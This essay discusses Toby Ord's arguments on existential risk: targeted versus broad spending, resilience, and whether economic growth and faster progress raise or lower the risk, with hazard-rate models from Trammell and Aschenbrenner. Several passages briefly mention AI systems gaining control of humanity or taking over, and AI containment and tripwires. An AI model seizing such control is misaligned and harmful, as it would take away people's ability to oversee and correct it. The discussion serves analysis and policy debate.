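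Ord thinks that peace and education probably reduce existential risk, but he objects to working on them mainly because so many others already do. The same objection applies to growth, and he is also unsure whether growth's overall effect is good or bad. He believes the effect is small next to that of direct work, and he advises people who care about the long-term future neither to promote growth nor to slow it. Someone who was certain that growth made humanity safer could reject this advice, but would still have to answer the objection that many others already work on it.

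### How neglected is targeted work?

In the book, Ord estimates that the world spends less than 0.001% of its economic product on targeted work. In 2020, that was less than about $850 million. He said at a Nuclear Threat Initiative seminar that humanity spends more on ice cream. He suggests raising this spending at least a hundredfold, and perhaps to 1% of world product in the long run.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as targeted. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the United States spent about $17 billion on biodefence in 2019, which is 20 times Ord's upper limit for spending on all risks in all countries. He must be leaving out nearly all biodefence spending, presumably because most of it deals with threats that could not destroy humanity's future. American biodefence spending reached $27 billion in 2026. An estimate from April 2024 put worldwide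 spending on preventing and containing outbreaks at about $130 billion, though 80,000 Hours adds that work on the very worst pandemics remains especially neglected. Spending on AI safety is harder to total because AI companies do much of the work themselves and rarely publish what it costs.

To test whether the argument holds with these larger numbers, suppose that broad work receives a tenth of world product, roughly the share Ord's ratio implies. If we count only spending aimed at existential catastrophe as targeted, and assume it has grown to ten times Ord's limit, broad work still receives a thousand times more. If we count the whole $130 billion as targeted, the ratio drops to a little under 100.

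Assume again that each doubling of money brings an equal benefit. With a ratio of 100, broad work is the better use of the next dollar only if doubling it would reduce risk 100 times as much as doubling targeted work would. If doubling targeted work removed 1% of all existential risk, doubling spending on things like education and peace would have to remove all of it, which is hard to believe. But if doubling targeted work removed only 0.1%, doubling broad work would need to remove just 10%, and it might. With Ord's original ratio of at least 10,000, targeted work would be the better use even if doubling it removed only 0.01% of the risk. His argument still works with the ratio of 100, but it needs evidence that targeted work is reasonably effective, which his critics found missing.

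### Resilience and indirect work

The same critics proposed first protecting whatever people need to survive and rebuild after any disaster, such as food, water, medicine and stored knowledge. Money could go to specific risks once resilience had reached an acceptable level, which they did not specify. They based this approach on Nassim Taleb's writing about "black swans", rare events with enormous effects that nobody predicted. Banks that trusted their own risk calculations needed rescuing in 2008, and the critics thought estimates of existential risk deserve even less trust.

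Resilience is a sensible response to unforeseen risks, and would also help after a pandemic or a nuclear winter. It offers much less protection against AI, which accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. Food stores, for example, would not stop an AI system from gaining control of humanity or free anyone from a permanent dictatorship.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and Tarsney (2023) asked how many kinds of action can predictably improve the far future. They found few, because the effects of most actions eventually become impossible to predict. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent, so preventing it makes a lasting difference. Most of the actions with a fairly solid long-term case reduce risks from technology, which supports Ord's argument. Greaves and Tarsney were much less sure about attempts to permanently improve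 values and political institutions, which huge numbers of people have pushed in competing directions for thousands of years.

But Greaves and Tarsney also point out that there are many ways to reduce technological risk, some of them indirect. Better education might produce voters who demand sounder policies and scientists who can carry them out. Better forecasting could show when dangerous AI is likely to arrive and who will build it. They agree with Ord that popular goals are often hard to advance further, but forecasting and health systems in poor countries are neglected. More than half of all countries fall short of the minimum standards in the International Health Regulations. Greaves and Tarsney are convinced by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 argument that bringing every country up to standard would save more lives per dollar than malaria nets do, even counting only the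 lives saved by preventing extinction.

Ord's point about money is therefore a reason to do neglected work. Targeted work is usually neglected, but a general improvement, such as a health system that can detect an outbreak early, may be a better use of money than a poor project in AI safety. The argument also applies only to the next dollar spent. Greaves and Tarsney note that it might support moving some resources to these risks, but less than 2% of world product, because nobody knows how quickly the best opportunities would run out.

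### The case without future generations

Governments have good reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes even if they care only about people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. For nuclear war they use his 5% estimate for a full-scale war, instead of his 0.1% for an existential catastrophe. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people or more over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

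American agencies already weigh the cost of safety rules against the lives they save, often valuing each life at $10 million or more. At that rate, a policy that cut the 1% risk by a tenth would save 340,000 American lives on average and be worth $3.4 trillion. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, cutting it by a tenth would still be worth $34 billion.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments following this ordinary method would reduce existential risk by almost as much as governments devoted to the long-term future. These governments would also avoid imposing the extreme sacrifices that worried Holt, which voters would reject anyway. Measures that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, would have to wait until people today were willing to pay for them.

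However, the method changes the priorities. If we divide 100 units in proportion to the risks of 10%, 3% and 5%, nuclear war, at 5%, gets 28 units instead of the 1 it gets under Ord's own figures. A war that killed billions but from which humanity recovered hardly counts in Ord's total, even though it would be almost as bad as extinction for people alive today.

### What Ord recommends

Ord ends the book with a list of policies and research projects. On AI, he wants countries to work together on safety and explore ways to govern advanced systems. He also calls for technical research on aligning AI with human values, containing it securely, and using tripwires to reveal dangerous behaviour.

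His proposals on biology are more specific. He would give the World Health Organization more money and power to detect new diseases quickly, and make high-security laboratories more open about their accidents. He would raise the Biological Weapons Convention's budget from $1.4 million, about the same as an average McDonald's restaurant's, to $80 million, to match the Chemical Weapons Convention's. He also wants companies that make DNA to order to screen every request for dangerous sequences. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives some reason to think this is achievable. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic requires synthetic DNA or RNA, and a small number of companies make the complex sequences. Screening by about 80% of providers could meaningfully reduce the risk, as long as attackers can't tell which ones screen.

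In *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, Aird liked the list but noted some gaps. Ord asks laboratories to report accidents but does not call for stricter safety standards or limits on the most dangerous experiments. He also offers no proposals specifically for the "other" human-caused risks in his table, such as dystopias. The list has ten proposals for natural risks, eight for climate change, seven for nuclear war, six for pandemics and four for AI, almost the reverse of their order in his table. These counts don't show how Ord would divide funding, but they suggest that people have much clearer ideas about what to do about asteroids than about AI.

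## Does growth add to the danger or protect against it?

Ord advises neither promoting economic growth nor slowing it, partly because he is unsure whether growth makes humanity safer. In *The Precipice* he gives evidence on both sides.

Technological progress created nearly all the danger in Ord's table, but he also credits it with most of the improvements in human life. Before industrialisation, 95% of people lived on less than two dollars a day, adjusted for inflation, compared with 10% now. Life expectancy was between 20 and 30 years for most of the time since farming began, and it is now 72. Ord thinks prosperity may also protect humanity, and he lists global economic stagnation as a risk factor, alongside other strains on our ability to make good decisions.

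Ord blames the danger on a lack of wisdom, so he rejects giving up technology. If humanity permanently gave up new inventions, it would lose most of what it could achieve, which would be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

Michael Aird thought Ord was too confident about stagnation. Aird thought stagnation was more likely than not to raise existential risk, but he could imagine kinds that would lower it. Ord discusses factors that raise risk over part of their range and lower it over the rest, and Aird would have used growth as an example. More growth might make the world safer when growth is unusually low but more dangerous when it is already high.

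### The cost of waiting

If growth is dangerous, humanity could slow down, and Ord thinks it would lose very little of its long-term potential by doing so. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, but Ord puts the loss at only about one part in five billion per year. A century's delay would therefore lose about one part in 50 million. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth about half a million times that loss.

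That calculation includes only the loss of galaxies. Slower growth also keeps living people poor for longer, and other dangers continue while humanity waits. Over a century, the expected loss from natural risks alone, at 1 in 10,000, is 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. A century at Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, with nothing done to reduce it, would be far worse, so delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to become safer.

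Ord would rather change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002. In his 2024 talk, Ord gave two examples of protection against pandemics. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was testing for. Cleaner indoor air would reduce the spread of airborne diseases, whether natural or engineered.

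### Moving all progress forward by a year

Many advocates of progress want more of every kind. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what would happen if science, technology, the economy and moral norms were all a year ahead of where they would otherwise be, and finds that the answer depends on how humanity ends.

Suppose humanity has five years left, and the quality of life in successive years would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Advancing progress by a year means skipping the first level.

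| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Progress advanced, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Progress advanced, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 14 |

If the end date is fixed, people exchange a year at level 1 for a year at level 6. If the end date also moves earlier, they lose the year at level 1 and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

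An asteroid strike or the death of the sun would come on the same date however fast we progressed, but nuclear war, exhausted resources or a fatal invention might come sooner if progress came sooner. Economists usually miss this difference because they assume that progress continues forever, so faster progress can always bring a better year forward. Ord finds this reasoning uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, in which the debt never comes due only because someone later can always pay it.

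Ord objects that historians can show how much progress has improved life without showing whether it has also shortened humanity's future. He doesn't claim that advancing progress is bad, or that humanity is more likely to end in one way than the other, and he doesn't deny that progress is better than stasis.

He also suggests how the case for progress could still hold. If life in the final years will be *n* times as good as life now, advancing progress by a year gains *n* − 1 when the end date is fixed and loses 1 when it isn't. The expected value is positive as long as the chance of a fixed date is greater than 1/*n*. If the final years are ten times as good as ours, that chance only has to be above 10%. Ord calls this approach promising, and the condition seems to me easier to meet than it looks, because a humanity that reached existential security might well last until something external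 ended it.

### Why the length of the future matters

Even a valuable advancement, however, has trouble competing with work on existential risk. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter written for an academic collection, draws humanity's value over time as a curve and treats the area under it as the value of the future. Moving the curve a year earlier, with the end date fixed, removes a slice at today's value and adds a slice at the final value. The gain is roughly

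(final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced.

The value of speeding up growth doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. But reducing a near-term existential risk raises the chance of getting the future's whole value, which is the average value per year times the number of years.

Suppose life is worth 1 per year today and will soon settle at 10. Advancing civilisation by a year gains 9 if humanity survives, whether it then lasts a thousand years or a million. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains about 100 if humanity lasts a thousand years, and about 100,000 if it lasts a million. Ord calculates that over a million-year future, a one-year advancement would be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier, since moving all of civilisation forward a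 year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

A permanent increase in the speed of progress could be worth more, because its effects accumulate. But most discoveries that seem to speed up progress permanently would have happened later anyway. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably brought it forward without permanently changing the pace of progress. And if quality of life eventually levels off, faster progress mostly means reaching that level sooner.

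Max Daniel made a similar point when he compared effective altruism with progress studies, a movement that studies how progress happens and how to get more of it. He argued that growth at modern rates can't continue for many thousands of years, so over the long run it matters much more whether humanity reaches a high plateau than when it does. Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, asked how much progress people worried about existential risk would give up for safety. He regards safety as part of progress.

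Ord could agree with Crawford that more progress is good by definition if "progress" means only changes that really make things better. But Ord points out that this definition wouldn't help anyone decide whether to speed up scientific research or raise productivity, the policies that advocates of progress usually want.

### Getting through the danger faster

The strongest reply to Ord is that growth could shorten the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given survival so far. If *X* is the hazard added up over all future time, the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). (Ord's 1 in 6 risk for one century corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.18 over that century.) If the hazard rate never falls below some fixed positive level, *X* is infinite and catastrophe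 is certain eventually.

Now suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and humanity must pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.2% per year. If the passage takes a century, *X* is 0.2 and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving it. If it takes fifty years, the chance is 90%. Staying at that stage would eventually be fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a reset that returned the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the reset were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner had already concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky", based on an earlier version of the work.

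This argument assumes that humanity eventually reaches safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it might by adding people's choices to their model. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard then rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their basic model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less wellbeing than the last.

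They illustrate this with a simulation that begins in 1949 and sets today's hazard at 0.1% per year. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. Even a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Cutting AI risk from Ord's estimate of 10% to 9% would raise the chance of survival by the same proportion. With Ord's higher total risk, the leap would help nearly twice as much, but targeted work would still look competitive.

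Thorstad considered a 2020 version of the model the best argument that the danger is temporary. According to a summary of his paper, he objected that risk in that version came from consumption, whereas the worst real dangers probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his criticism. They still have to assume that a society could always lower the hazard by keeping its consumption steady and spending everything it gained from new technology on safety. Wealth wouldn't help if some invention made destruction cheap and protection impossibly expensive.

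They also give an example in which faster growth is disastrous. Let the hazard at time *t* be *A*(*t*)/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is technology and the denominator represents safety measures that improve at their own pace. If technology grows as *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*, the total hazard is

*X* = ∫₀^∞ (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2) d*t*,

which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.5, *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. With *k* = 1.5, technology outruns the safety measures, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

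So the case for general acceleration depends on safety accelerating too. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, it does so because governments respond sensibly to the danger, but the two acknowledge that real governments may not. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

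Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since qualified their position. In a December 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025). Below that rate, faster technological development makes people both richer and safer. Above it, people have to choose between wealth and safety, which is close to what Aird suspected.

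### State risk and transition risk

Faster growth reduces some types of risk more than others. State risk builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, such as a nuclear standoff, so getting through the standoff in half the time halves the risk. Transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another, as when someone first switches on a new kind of machine. Making the same transitions in half the time doesn't halve that risk.

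Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for cases in between. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power *z*, the total risk of a given transition is proportional to speed raised to the power *z* − 1, assuming policy doesn't change. When *z* is 1, doubling the speed leaves the total risk unchanged. When *z* is 2, perhaps because hurried developers make more mistakes, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. When *z* is 0.5, it cuts the total risk by 29%. Policy can improve these odds if one safety measure covers many dangers. A system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens protects against ten risky experiments as effectively as against one, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

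Ord's pessimistic case, in which the total falls from 15 to 14, matches pure transition risk, because the fatal invention is as likely as before but arrives a year earlier. He accepts that state risk is different, and notes in the trajectory chapter that an advancement might be good after all if skipping a year also meant skipping that year's danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed may not reduce transition risk, and they agree with Ord that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the overall pace. All three agree on the mathematics but disagree about what to presume in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think people concerned only with survival should often welcome general technological advances, while Ord thinks nobody has yet made that case.

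His two largest named risks probably differ in this way. The danger from AI lies mostly in a transition, the creation of something more intelligent than humanity, and rushing it could easily make a loss of control more likely. Engineered pandemics look more like a state risk, because once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, the chance that one of them will do so grows with time. Faster progress towards universal detection and clean air would shorten the period of exposure.

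### When AI drives the growth

In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, addressed this question in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, which the Australian Treasury published. Leigh argues that the composition and governance of growth matter more than whether growth in general is good or bad for survival. In his account, risk rises with dangerous capability and falls with defensive capacity, and markets favour dangerous capability because a company that builds a more powerful system keeps much of the profit, while the benefits of a safeguard go largely to its rivals and to people not yet born. He wants economists to ask how every frontier technology affects the hazard rate as well as output.

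That is Ord's differential approach in economic terms, and it is hard to apply for the same reason. Leigh points out that better biological modelling can improve both vaccines and pathogens, and that faster DNA synthesis helps both medical researchers and attackers. Governments can still favour clearly defensive measures, such as rapid diagnostics and secure laboratories, but they can't classify all of biology as either safe or dangerous.

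The two are even harder to separate with AI, because the technology that might speed up all other progress is also the largest danger in Ord's table. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers futures ranging from unprecedented abundance to extinction after an AI takeover. Leigh reports that under some of its assumptions, people would prefer never to develop such AI. Ord has granted that advancing AI might advance nearly everything else, but he still thought it easier to reduce existential risk by one in a million than to bring AI forward by a year without adding more risk than the advance was worth.

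AI may also arrive before wealth has made societies cautious. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft of Aschenbrenner's work asked why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk mostly cover 20 to 100. In the 2024 simulation, society makes no sacrifices for safety until around 2049, which is later than Ord's median date of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world. The simulation's authors say a small change to the model would make those sacrifices start sooner.

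Present spending suggests the response is already late. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated that even people who gave no weight to future generations should be willing to spend more than 8% of GDP on reducing existential risk from AI. Ord put the world's targeted spending on all existential risks at less than 0.001% of GDP.

One reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the argument for speed would probably fail if the risk peaked high enough, as it might with AI. But if humanity must cross the peak anyway, crossing it quickly is still better, even if the peak is high. The argument fails if extra time would let safety researchers lower the peak. The reader suggested devoting a larger share of resources to safety without slowing growth, which would help in either case.

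Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence, and his figures give a rough idea of how much risk it might add. Without AI, his table implies a risk of about 9% over the century, or 0.09% per year. If safe AI would end all those other dangers, a ten-year moratorium would expose humanity to them for ten more years, adding about 0.9 percentage points of risk. To offset that, the moratorium would have to reduce the risk from AI from 10% to about 9%. Successful safety research during those years might well do that, but without such progress the moratorium would leave humanity worse off.
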